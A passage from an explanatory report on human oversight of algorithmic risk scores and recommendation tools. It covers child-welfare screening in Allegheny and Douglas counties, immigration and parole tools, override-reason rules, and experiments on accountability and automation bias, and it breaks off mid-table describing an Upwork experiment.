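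Such an explanation could be more useful than a US notice. The applicant with a 15% default risk could learn that either lower card balances or a longer credit history would have been enough, whereas a US lender could just list both factors. But the EU approach may work less well for someone who passes the score but is refused by an underwriter. If the underwriter used real judgment, Article 22 may not apply, and an explanation of the score would cover the step the applicant passed. Regulation B's rule for combined systems would entitle the same applicant to the underwriter's reason.

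## Risk scores in the case files of public agencies

US lenders must give refused applicants reasons, but a parent investigated by a child-protection agency may never learn that a risk score contributed to the decision to investigate. Associated Press (2022) quoted a family-court lawyer who said that many people did not know agencies were using such scores, and that families should be entitled to all the information in their file. How much someone can learn from a file depends on who saw the score, whether anyone put it in the file, and whether the agency recorded decisions that departed from it.

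### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its screening tool in August 2016. When someone reports concerns about a child, a call screener gathers the details and recommends whether to "screen in" the report, which means opening an investigation, or screen it out. A supervisor reviews the recommendation. State law requires the county to investigate every report that meets the legal definition of abuse, so the tool can affect only the other reports, most of which allege neglect.

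*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a statistical model that estimates the chance that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. The model uses county data on everyone named in the child protection report, such as earlier reports, jail records and court cases, but not race. It gives each child in the household a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score.

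For some families the screener sees no number at all. An April 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes three displays:

| Family | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 18 to 20, with a child under 16 | "High-risk protocol", without the number | Investigate |
| Score of 1 to 12, with all children 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", without the number | Do not investigate |
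| All others | The number | None |

Supervisors can override either default. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that a supervisor must explicitly approve a decision to screen out a high-risk family, but not a decision to screen in a low-risk one.

Anyone who reads the record later needs to know the display rules in force on the day as well as the score. The screener probably never saw a stored score of 19, because the screen showed only a label and a default. The rules have also changed. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a version of the low-risk protocol that applied to scores below 11 in families with no child under 12. For a household of teenagers with a score of 12, the screener would have seen a number under that version and a default under the 2024 one.

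According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), screeners must generate a score before they finalize a decision and cannot alter it by hand, and the county keeps the scores for quality assurance and evaluation. This improved on the earlier record in one respect, because before 2016 the county could not confirm that screeners had looked up a family's history in its databases, as they were supposed to.

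Recalculating a missing score would be unreliable. The county has to expunge old reports on a schedule, beginning one year and 120 days after an unfounded report, and the model can't use a report once it is expunged. A software fault also gave screeners some wrong scores until February 2019, so the score they saw may differ from the one the model should have produced.

A case may also have more than one score. In interviews described in the county's 2024 summary, screeners said they had rerun the tool with slightly different data to work out how it calculated the score. They were trying to understand the model, unlike the loan officers who changed applicants' details to get a passing rating. But if the county kept only the last run, its records would also be missing the earlier scores.

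### Overrides by supervisors and differences between screeners

Supervisors have often overridden the high-risk default. The county's summary cites an early study in which they overrode about a quarter of what were then called "mandatory" screen-ins. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) examined 1,494 such referrals from December 2016 to July 2018, about 37% of which were not screened in. The two figures may cover different periods. Screeners could also recommend a "field screen", a preliminary check on whether an investigation was warranted, and the studies may have counted those differently.

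Researchers can calculate these rates because a departure from the default counts as an override. The supervisor's approval shows who departed from the default, but the approval alone does not show why.

Most scores in the middle of the scale have no default recommendation, so when a screener sees a 15 and recommends screening out, there is no override to record. An analyst can still test whether decisions follow the score across thousands of referrals. Cheng and Chouldechova did this for 28,736 referrals between December 2016 and December 2019. They compared 11 senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool arrived, with 16 junior screeners, who had started later and also handled at least 300.

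Among referrals with similar recorded characteristics, each extra point on the risk score was associated with a rise of 0.8 percentage points in the chance that a senior screener would screen the referral in, and 1.1 percentage points for a junior screener. Between scores of 1 and 20, the lowest and highest possible, the difference is about 15 percentage points for senior screeners and 21 for junior ones. Senior screeners also screened in more referrals at every score.

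One explanation is that screeners who had learned the job without the tool trusted their own judgment more, but the data don't establish this. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, and the data may not have captured that complexity. The 49 temporary screeners also complicate the explanation, because their decisions followed the score no more closely than the senior screeners' did. The junior screeners might also have independently given more weight to the same family history that the model uses.

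### Hiding the score from investigators

According to the county's 2024 summary, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score after the county decides to investigate, so it cannot be in the file they work from. Screeners work in a central office and investigators in regional ones, so they also have little chance to discuss the score.

The county hid the score from investigators to avoid biasing them, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported. An investigator who knew that a family had scored 19 might treat an untidy kitchen as evidence of neglect. Hiding the score also protects the data used to check the model. The model predicts removals, and if a high score made investigators more likely to seek a removal, the model would appear more accurate than it was.

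Evaluators have relied on this separation. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that, after the county adopted the tool, a larger share of the children it investigated needed further help. A child counted as needing help if staff opened a case or, when they did not, if someone reported the child again within 60 days. Because the staff who opened cases did not know the scores, the evaluators concluded that screeners were choosing different families to investigate. If those staff had seen the scores, even a clear rise would have been hard to interpret. The county's later summary calls the evidence on case openings inconclusive because another analysis found a fall.

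The separation is not perfect. Investigators know that the county chose to investigate, so if the allegation looks minor, they may guess that the score was high.

Leaving the risk score out of a case file can mislead later readers. Suppose a teacher reports that a boy often comes to school in dirty clothes. The screener might have dismissed the report, but the family scores 19, the software defaults to an investigation, and the supervisor leaves the default in place. The investigator finds a more serious problem, and a court later removes the boy. The file contains the teacher's report, the decision to investigate and the investigator's findings, but not the score. The parents' lawyer would naturally assume that the dirty clothes had prompted the investigation, and would have no reason to ask which records had produced the score or whether they were correct.

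This problem is probably not rare, because the default seems to affect which families the county investigates. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool reduced the gap in screen-in rates between Black and White children by about 3 percentage points, mainly among high-risk referrals, where the default usually applies. Two of those colleagues, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped develop the tool, so they are not independent evaluators, but the finding fits how the software works.

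Officials in Douglas County, Colorado, debated the same choice when they adopted a similar tool. Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019) describe both sides in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*. Investigators who did not know about a high score might not understand why they had to look into a seemingly innocuous allegation, and so might miss the chance to offer the family preventive services, which could have been the reason for screening it in. But knowing the score could interfere with their clinical judgment. The county decided to withhold the score from investigators, at least at first, and to try not to assign an investigation to anyone who had taken part in the screening decision.

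The concern about bias is much weaker after an investigation than during it. An agency could put the score, the display and the default in a sealed part of the file and open it later. Choosing when to open it would be difficult, because a removal case can continue in court for months while caseworkers are still assessing the family, and the parents' lawyer would want the score before the hearing. But the concern about bias only justifies restricting access for a time, not leaving the score out of the file permanently.

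### What caseworkers said in Douglas County

Douglas County's tool also gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years. Teams of caseworkers and supervisors discuss most reports the day after they arrive. During a four-week trial, the teams saw the score before their discussion at first, then switched to seeing it afterwards. Showing it first could save time, but some people feared that teams would screen in any report with a high score without further thought. The county decided that teams should reach a decision before seeing the score, then consider whether to change it.

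Under this procedure, staff form their own view before they see the score, but the team records its decision only after seeing it. That initial view is lost unless someone records it too.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes verbatim transcripts of meetings covering 207 reports. The county videotaped 52 meetings soon after the tool's introduction, and 41 of the recordings were usable. The team had access to the score for a randomly chosen subset of the reports. Discussions averaged about 12 minutes per report.

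Very high and very low scores got the most attention. If such a score matched the team's view, the caseworkers acknowledged this and moved on, and they never questioned any score they agreed with.

The caseworkers largely disregarded scores in the middle, because an 8 or a 12 didn't help them decide whether to investigate. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also displayed the share of children with each score who were later removed from home, which was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20. A team could have used those percentages to choose a cutoff, but the caseworkers discussed only the score.

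When a score contradicted their decision, they usually explained it away. Their explanations fell into three groups:

- The model gave too much weight to the past. One team screened out a family with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them.
- It gave too much weight to particular risk factors, such as alcohol. Caseworkers thought a parent's drinking mattered mainly if it endangered the child, for example through drunk driving.
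- It lacked context, such as custody arrangements, the reliability of the person reporting, or help that the family was already receiving.

The last objection was often sound, because the model did not use the description of the current incident. Other objections rested on mistakes. For example, caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but this model did not use those records. A reader who knew the model's inputs could have spotted the error only if the team had written its explanation in the file.

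Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had planned to screen out an allegation of physical abuse because the report lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team changed its decision. In the other, the team was going to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. A score of 20 prompted the team to alert the colleagues handling that referral and propose a joint investigation.

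The transcripts distinguish cases that would look alike, or be hard to interpret, in a file containing only the score and the final decision:

| What happened in the meeting | What the score and final decision would suggest |
|---|---|
| The team planned to screen out, saw a 16 and changed its mind | Agreement |
| The team planned to screen in, saw a high score and moved on | Agreement |
| The team screened out a family despite a 19, after discussing why the score was too high | An override without a reason |
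| The team was unsure, saw an 8 and found it no help | A low score that may have influenced the decision |

The first two rows matter most for responsibility, and noting the team's preliminary decision would be enough to tell them apart.

Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions across the referrals. The transcripts show that the teams consulted the tool as instructed, and often discussed it, before keeping their original decision. An analyst with only the files could have found the same lack of association, but might have concluded that the teams were ignoring the tool.

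The study covers one county in the tool's early months, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. Both the tool and the meetings have since changed. The researchers must destroy the data when their agreement with the county ends, so the transcripts are not a permanent addition to the case files.

### Scores that only morning teams could see

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) is a larger study that covers nearly three years but has less detail about each decision. It examines about 130,000 observations, each pairing a child with a report, from an unnamed county in the western United States. The county introduced a similar 1 to 20 score in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, the software could show the score to screening teams that met in the morning but not to those that met in the afternoon.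 Vaithianathan had led the development of the Allegheny tool.

The county encouraged but did not require the supervisors who led the meetings to consult the score, and it recorded whether they did. Teams used the tool in 4,424 (36%) of the 12,243 observations in one sample from after the launch, a rate that many agencies could not calculate for their own tools.

Haim and Vaithianathan report modest effects. With the tool, teams screened in fewer low-risk referrals and sent more of the accepted cases to an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. In the model with the most controls, the screen-in rate for low-risk referrals was about 9 percentage points lower when teams used the tool and about 4 points lower when it was merely available. The effects faded over time, even though teams consulted the tool more often. Anyone judging the tool's influence from a log of who opened the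 score would therefore have thought it was growing when it was probably shrinking.

These estimates are less secure than the design suggests. Ideally, the researchers would have compared the change in morning decisions after the launch with the change in afternoon decisions. They describe their method this way, but also report that unreliable timestamps prevented them from telling morning and afternoon sessions apart throughout the period, which made the comparison impossible. The sessions also differed in the kinds of reports they handled. The paper's summary reports no effect on higher-risk referrals, but in one of its models the tool's availability raises the screen-in rate for high-risk referrals by about 5 points.

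The screen displayed a color and a risk category along with the number. The county deliberately did not specify what staff should do in each category, so no one could identify an override from its records. Staff may still have treated the colors as advice. When a family's estimated risk was just high enough to move it from orange ("high") to red ("very high"), teams were more likely to screen it in and to order a formal investigation. Most of the other category changes had no clear effect. A record of the number without the color would omit something that may have influenced the team.

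### Working notes in Canada's Chinook tool

Allegheny County keeps its risk scores but withholds them from the people who work on the case. Canada's immigration department did not keep some of the material its own officers had produced. The department's Chinook tool is a spreadsheet that displays information from many visa applications together, along with risk indicators, so that officers can process the applications faster. The department says Chinook does not use AI or make decisions. The tool is closer to a rule-based display than to Allegheny's statistical model.

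Officers could make working notes in the spreadsheet, but the department did not keep it. The department did keep the decision and notes that officers entered in its main case management system, which holds the official record. If an officer reacted to a risk indicator but did not mention it there, a later reader might have no way to know.

In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant for a work permit challenged a refusal partly because of Chinook. The Federal Court accepted that software had helped to assemble the material but found that a visa officer had made the decision. It held that it had to judge whether the decision was reasonable on the record, regardless of any part AI had played. The ruling did not settle whether discarding working notes could itself be unfair.

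This approach gives applicants some protection, because the court can set aside a refusal that the official record does not support, even without knowing what Chinook displayed. But if the officer's stated reasons are adequate, the applicant may be unable to show that a risk indicator was the real reason.

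## Rules that require written reasons only for disagreement

A one-sided reason rule requires a written explanation for overriding a recommendation but not for agreeing with it. Overriding therefore takes more effort than agreeing, as it does in Allegheny County, where a supervisor must explicitly approve a departure from the high-risk default. Many of the drug alerts described earlier require a reason from a doctor who prescribes the drug anyway but not from one who cancels the order. Immigration and parole authorities have adopted versions of the rule for decisions that can lead to deportation or more time in prison.

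### The case for the rule

The argument for a one-sided reason rule has three premises:

1. The tool is right more often than the person.
2. Arbitrary treatment enters mainly where people depart from the tool.
3. Writing a reason costs little.

If all three are true, the rule directs effort to the decisions most likely to be wrong or unfair and lets staff handle the rest quickly.

To test the first premise, suppose a caseworker makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. Without the tool, the caseworker would get 700 right. The tool gets 800 right. The caseworker forms a view, sees the output, and then decides:

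| Who was right at first | Cases | Caseworker follows the tool | Caseworker overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Only the tool | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Only the caseworker | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Neither | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 880 | 120 |

When the caseworker and the tool disagree at first, the tool is right twice as often. In yes-or-no decisions, the more accurate party is always right in most disagreements, so the tool's greater overall accuracy is a reason to be suspicious of the caseworker's initial disagreements. But an override happens only when the caseworker still disagrees after seeing the tool's output. The caseworker gives way in 180 of the 300 disagreements and is right in 70 of the 120 that remain. The final decisions are correct in 820 cases, more than either would get right alone. Most of a person's overrides can therefore be correct even when the tool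 is more accurate overall.

Allegations that underwriters at Earnest, a student loan company, made undocumented exceptions support the second premise. But agreement can be arbitrary too. If a supervisor overrides the default for one family and leaves it in place for a similar one, the unfairness lies in the difference between the two decisions, but only the override comes with an explanation. The European loan officers who changed applicants' details until the score passed also appeared to agree with the model.

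The third premise is the hardest to reconcile with the rule's purpose. Giving a reason takes very little effort if the software accepts a blank field, as the older VA system did. A reason that a reviewer could check against the file takes longer to write, but an auditor can learn more from it.

### The case against it

One objection is that the rule makes people follow recommendations they think are wrong. Suppose a caseworker would do up to ten minutes of extra work to get a case right, and a written reason takes two minutes. Let p be the caseworker's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong. Overriding changes the chance of a correct decision from 1 − p to p, which is worth 10 × (2p − 1) minutes of work. That exceeds two minutes only if p is above 0.6. If the reason takes five minutes, p has to be above 0.75.

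A supporter of the rule might want to discourage overrides by caseworkers who are only somewhat sure. If caseworkers who feel 60% sure are right only half the time, their overrides are no better than a coin toss. But the rule also discourages caseworkers who judge their own certainty well, and it places the greatest burden on those with the least time.

How much a required reason discourages overrides depends on the tool and on how demanding the requirement is. Clinicians who had to give a reason still overrode most drug interaction alerts, probably because picking one from a menu takes a second or two and many of the alerts were not worth following. Having to write a paragraph that a manager will read is a much stronger deterrent.

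Another objection is that the rule leaves agreements unexamined. In the example, the caseworker makes 180 wrong decisions, of which 50 are overrides and 130 are agreements. In 30 of those agreements, the caseworker was right at first but switched to the AI's wrong recommendation. The rule requires no explanation for any of the 130.

The resulting file also contains reasoning for only 120 of the 1,000 cases. A later reader cannot tell whether the caseworker studied the other 880 or just clicked "accept". If something goes wrong, a critic can challenge the caseworker's written reasoning only where the caseworker overrode the recommendation. People who expect to answer for their decisions may notice this difference.

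### Immigration recommendations in the UK

The UK Home Office uses a rule-based tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It searches immigration records for people who meet certain conditions and recommends an action for staff to consider next. A member of staff then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes internal documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests, which reportedly show that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that officials with targets and backlogs will be tempted to approve recommendations uncritically. It adds that the Home Office has listed people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status in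 thousands of cases. An official who accepts a recommendation based on such an error does not have to write anything that might reveal it.

The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). It also told the regulator that IPIC only suggests which cases to work on, and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. The Commissioner accepted this description and let the Home Office keep parts of the documents secret, because those parts could help people avoid enforcement. Privacy International disputes that the tool is this limited, since the training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and the settlement scheme for EU citizens.

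The two accounts are compatible on the rule that officials must explain only their rejections. A department can encourage staff to reject bad recommendations and still give them more work when they do. Staff with no target for acceptances may still have a target for the number of cases they handle, which would make it harder to find time for written explanations. The Home Office could investigate by measuring how long officials spend on the recommendations they accept. A better test would be to drop the explanation requirement for some randomly chosen teams and see whether they reject more.

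An acceptance in IPIC becomes a decision only when staff enter the action in the main casework system. An official might accept a recommendation, then notice a problem and never enter the action. IPIC would still show an acceptance, even though the final outcome departed from the recommendation and nobody had to explain why.

In August 2025 the group complained to the regulator. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* covers IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses to review electronic monitoring. It argues that unclear guidance and "design nudges" lead officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. It also claims that human involvement may sometimes be so slight that a decision is solely automated, and Article 22 of the UK GDPR restricts such decisions. As in the SCHUFA case, whether a decision is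 solely automated would depend partly on how often officials depart from the output and how carefully they consider it. Privacy International's page on the complaint listed no outcome as of May 2026.

### Job seekers in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used a points-based tool to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed the person at a computer and chose from set answers. The tool gave each of 24 pieces of information between 0 and 8 points, and the resulting profile determined what help the person could apply for. About a third of people fell into the third profile, which gave access to very little help.

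The clerk could change the profile before approving it, but clerks did so in less than 1% of cases, according to official data cited in Tarkowski's *Poland*, a country report from the research group AlgorithmWatch. That low rate may not reflect near-total agreement. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job center staff called the tool useless in their everyday work, so many of them must have approved profiles from a tool they did not value.

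*Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, suggests some reasons for this. The rules made it difficult to change a person's category. The designers meant the tool to be advisory, but many clerks treated its answer as final. Others adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person wanted, which they could have done by choosing different answers during the interview. The question about the main obstacle to finding work, for example, had 22 possible answers. The data would not have shown such a change as an override, so clerks may have departed from the tool's results in more than 1% of cases.

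It is unclear whether clerks had to write a reason when they changed a profile. The Polish figures are therefore evidence that people seldom formally override a tool when the rules make it difficult, but they do not isolate the effect of requiring an explanation. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same tool, found that policy, organization, professionalism and technology all shaped how well staff could oversee it. A rule requiring reasons only for changes would have been at most one influence among several.

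Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the tool in 2018, and the government stopped using it the following year. This did not settle the question either, because the challenge, as Tarkowski explains, concerned the lack of a way to appeal and the legal basis for collecting personal data.

### Parole in New York

New York's parole board applies a one-sided rule that favors the person being considered for release. The board receives scores from COMPAS, a commercial statistical tool with separate scales for factors such as the risk of a new arrest and the need for help with drug use. Since 2017, section 8002.2 of the state's parole regulations has required that when the board departs from these scores to deny release, it must name the scale it departed from and give a reason specific to the person. A separate state law requires detailed reasons for every denial.

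| Scores | Decision | What the board must explain |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Release | Nothing |
| Low risk | Denial | The denial, and why it departed from the scale |
| High risk | Denial | The denial, but not why it accepted the scores |
| High risk | Release | Nothing |

The rule doesn't require written reasons when a board agrees with the recommendation, or when it departs from the recommendation to release someone. The extra work falls on a board that wants to keep a low-risk person in prison. This is easier to defend than IPIC's arrangement, because a wrongful denial deprives someone of liberty, and that person needs to know the reason to challenge it.

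The rule is less useful to someone whose score is wrongly high. If a clerical error adds an offense to a person's history, the board can accept the inflated score and deny release. It must explain the denial, but the departure rule doesn't require it to examine the score.

It can also be hard to establish that a departure occurred, because COMPAS measures risks and needs but does not recommend release or denial. New York law allows the board to refuse parole if release would so diminish the seriousness of the crime as to undermine respect for the law. A board that refuses a low-risk person on this ground can argue that it accepted the score and did not depart from it. Whether the duty to explain applies then depends on how the board describes its decision.

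### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The systems in the UK, Poland and New York provide no comparison between decisions made with and without a rule that requires reasons only for disagreement. A software fault in Allegheny County provides indirect evidence on the related question of whether people follow a tool's errors when departing from it takes extra effort.

For a time after the county introduced its screening tool, the software calculated some of the model's inputs incorrectly, so screeners saw some scores that were too high or too low and did not know which ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with the scores the model would have given with correct inputs.

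Two families might both have a displayed score of 19 when the correct score is 19 for one and 12 for the other. Screeners who followed the displayed score would screen in both kinds of family equally often. Screeners who relied on information from the call and the county's records would screen in the second kind less often.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong. This was true even among the highest scores, where staff needed a supervisor's approval to override the default. They still overrode most of those errors, though their decisions leaned slightly toward the tool.

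The fault let analysts separate the influence of a family's history from that of its score. A family with a troubling history usually gets a high score, so when a screener investigates, an analyst can't tell which of the two was responsible. Here the score sometimes conflicted with the history, and staff followed the history more than they would have if they had simply followed the score on the screen.

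Several other explanations remain entangled:

- Staff may have noticed that a score looked wrong, or they may have decided from the records without giving the score much weight. Both would produce the same pattern.
- The approval requirement applied only to the highest scores. The slight lean toward the tool could come from the extra step, from the display, or from the greater fear of dismissing a family that appeared to be at high risk.
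- The fault did not strike at random. It affected families with particular kinds of records, and those families may have been easier or harder to judge than others.
- The corrected score is still only a prediction. A decision that matched it was not necessarily right for the child.

The study also concerns supervisor approval, which, unlike a written reason, brings in a second person who may catch a mistake by the screener or the tool. The results are good evidence against the strongest version of the first objection, that any added effort makes people accept whatever the tool recommends. They may not apply to staff who know less about the case, since Allegheny's screeners had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history themselves.

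### Alternatives to the one-sided rule

An institution could instead require reasons for every decision, for a random sample, or only where the person's first view and the output differ. The 1,000 decisions from the earlier example give a rough idea of the costs, if each reason takes two minutes and the choice of rule doesn't change what the caseworker decides:

| Reasons required for | Reasons written | Wrong decisions with a reason (of 180) | Time |
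|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only | 120 | 50 | 4 hours |
| Every decision | 1,000 | 180 | 33 hours |
| A random 10% of decisions | 100 | About 18 | 3 hours |
| All overrides and a random 10% of agreements | 208 | About 63 | 7 hours |
| Cases where the first view and the output differ | 300 | 80 | 10 hours, plus the time to record 1,000 first views |

Requiring written reasons for every decision removes the extra work of overriding, because agreeing then takes the same paperwork. The settlement with Earnest comes close to this, since the company must document judgments that match the model as well as those that don't. The main risk is empty text, as with the drug alerts, because people who have to explain every agreement would probably often write "agree with score". The rule seems better suited to a parole board that spends some time on each case than to a nurse who answers dozens of alerts.

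Requiring written reasons for a random sample of cases adds little work and covers agreements as well as disagreements. But if staff learn that a case is in the sample before they decide it, they may take more care than usual, and the sample won't represent their ordinary work. If they learn afterwards, they may invent a justification for something they barely considered. Most of the people affected would still have no reason in their files, so sampling is more useful for checking a tool or an office than for explaining one decision. According to the ICO notice, the Home Office already uses random samples to check its data and business rules every year. It could also sample accepted recommendations and ask a second official to judge each case without seeing IPIC's recommendation, which would test the agreements without relying on anyone's account of their own reasoning.

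**Where the first view and the output differ.** This is the only option in the table that singles out people who changed their minds. In the study of ear images described earlier, a one-sided rule would have required reasons only in the 104 cases where clinicians disagreed with the AI and did not switch to its answer. This option would also have covered the 395 cases where they switched, in which the AI may have corrected a mistake or introduced one.

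The study did not test whether clinicians required to explain those changes would do so honestly or make better decisions. People could also avoid the extra work by entering the answer they expected the tool to give as their first view. To guard against this, the software would have to lock in the first view before showing the output, and an auditor would have to watch for first views that matched the tool suspiciously often.

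Douglas County's child-welfare teams already reach a decision before they see the score, so recording that decision would take seconds. This approach is harder to apply to sepsis alerts, which are meant to draw attention to patients the nurse may not have been thinking about. In that case, the nurse has no initial view to record. To examine agreement with these alerts, a hospital would have to use sampling or compare the nurse's answer with the tests and drugs staff had ordered before the alert appeared.

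## How being logged changes whether people follow the AI

A rule that requires reasons only for overrides makes disagreement take more time. A log that managers read could also make it risky for someone's standing at work. The chilling claim is that a person who knows that someone will record and review their disagreements will disagree less often, including when the AI is wrong. It has four premises:

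1. The person knows that the log exists.
2. They expect someone to review it.
3. They expect the reviewer to judge disagreement more harshly than agreement.
4. They respond by changing the decision, and not just what they write about it.

The last premise matters because people can satisfy a reviewer without following the AI. A nurse who thinks an alert is wrong might click "will notify MD immediately" and never call the doctor.

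A fall in overrides would not be enough to prove the claim, because some of the missing overrides might have been mistakes. A good test counts correct and wrong recommendations separately:

| Effect of review | Correct recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| Chilled disagreement | Same or more | More |
| Fewer careless overrides | More | Same or fewer |
| Fewer careless agreements | Same or more | Fewer |
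| A show of independence | Fewer | Fewer |

### What accountability does to judgment

In psychology, accountability means expecting to have to justify your decisions to someone. In 1999 Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on its effects and concluded that it makes people think harder and more self-critically only under certain conditions. People have to learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know which answer their audience prefers. They also have to believe that the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and will judge how they made the decision rather than how it turned out.

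People who have to justify a decision to an audience can sometimes avoid thinking it through. Someone who knows what the audience wants can give that answer, while someone who doesn't know has to prepare for various objections and may notice weaknesses in their first impression. Someone who learns about the audience only after committing to a decision tends to defend it. And if a manager judges only results, a careful decision that turns out badly still counts against the person who made it, so they have a reason to choose whatever will be easiest to excuse.

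Tetlock told Julie Beck of *The Atlantic* that accountability almost always changes how people decide, but not always for the better. Hall (2015), a review of research on accountability at work, reports that it can weaken or strengthen biases. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasize information acceptable to the people they answered to, even if it was not the most accurate.

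By these standards, a monthly count of overrides sent to the managers who introduced the tool is a poor form of accountability. It would probably encourage conformity, because staff can guess what the managers want and the count doesn't include how anyone reached a decision. Staff would have more reason to think carefully if they expected an experienced colleague to ask about a few of their decisions, including some where they agreed with the tool, and didn't know whether that colleague trusted it. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of an earlier paper by Tetlock, argues that people give self-protective accounts in performance reviews and accident investigations because the audience's expectations are usually predictable.

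### Experiments with automated aids

Psychologists first studied accountability and automation in simulated cockpits. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not announce it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

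In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students performed simulated flying tasks, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The students with the aid knew it could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. They still followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same events. But the aid improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to 89.

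In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability would reduce such errors, again with students in simulated flight. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds than students held accountable for other aspects of the task or for nothing. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a related result from 52 students identifying targets in a combat simulation. Those whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable.

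Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that telling professional pilots they would be held accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, although this could be because careful pilots are more likely to say they feel accountable. The instruction may have had little effect because pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes. The same could be true of doctors and caseworkers.

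These students were held accountable for how well they performed, and nobody told them that contradicting the aid would look bad. The experiments show that accountability can reduce careless agreement, but they don't test what happens when people expect a reviewer to agree with the aid.

More recently, *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested the effect of requiring written reasons without any reviewer. University students wrote a short research proposal, and each received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model. The researchers had designed four of the suggestions to be flawed, including one that cited an invented theory with fictitious references. All 129 students in the main comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and a random half also had to write a reason for every decision.

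| | No reasons | Reasons for every decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The share of correct decisions, counting both sound suggestions accepted and flawed ones rejected, rose from about 58% to 73% when students wrote reasons. The students answered anonymously, so fear of a reviewer cannot explain the improvement. It came from writing the reasons or from the extra time this took. Excluding students who accepted everything, the median time for the eight decisions was about five minutes with reasons and two without.

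Requiring students to give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing may have been important, since it left no quick way to accept a suggestion. The requirement improved decisions on average, but many of the reasons were poor. When students accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often wrote a vague endorsement such as "worth adding", from which a reader of the file would learn little.

### Whether people know about the log and expect a reader

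A log can only deter people who know about it, and most of the European loan officers who changed applicants' details did not know about their bank's archive. Clinicians who do know about a log may have little reason to expect anyone to read it. At the VA, for example, no group is responsible for monitoring overrides. Clinicians override most drug interaction alerts even when the software stores their responses, so storage alone doesn't stop people from disagreeing, though it could still have a small effect.

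Underwriters at US banks have had more reason to expect review, because bank regulators have long watched override rates. An underwriter who wanted a lower override rate could refuse fewer applicants with passing scores, approve fewer with failing scores, or both, and these changes would affect different people. There seems to be no published study of how the rate of either kind of override changes when a bank starts reviewing individual underwriters' overrides.

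### Workers who relied less on AI when an evaluator could see it

The closest thing to a clean test is an experiment on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 US workers, one of whom later withdrew, to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear" and "truck". Workers chose a category for each image, then saw the AI's choice and, if it differed, could keep their answer or switch. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, that a human resources specialist would score them, and that the scores would influence who got a second job at double the pay.

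The software tracked every switch to the AI's answer for all the workers. About a third knew that the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were correct. The rest knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched.

| | Specialist sees accuracy only | Specialist also sees switches |
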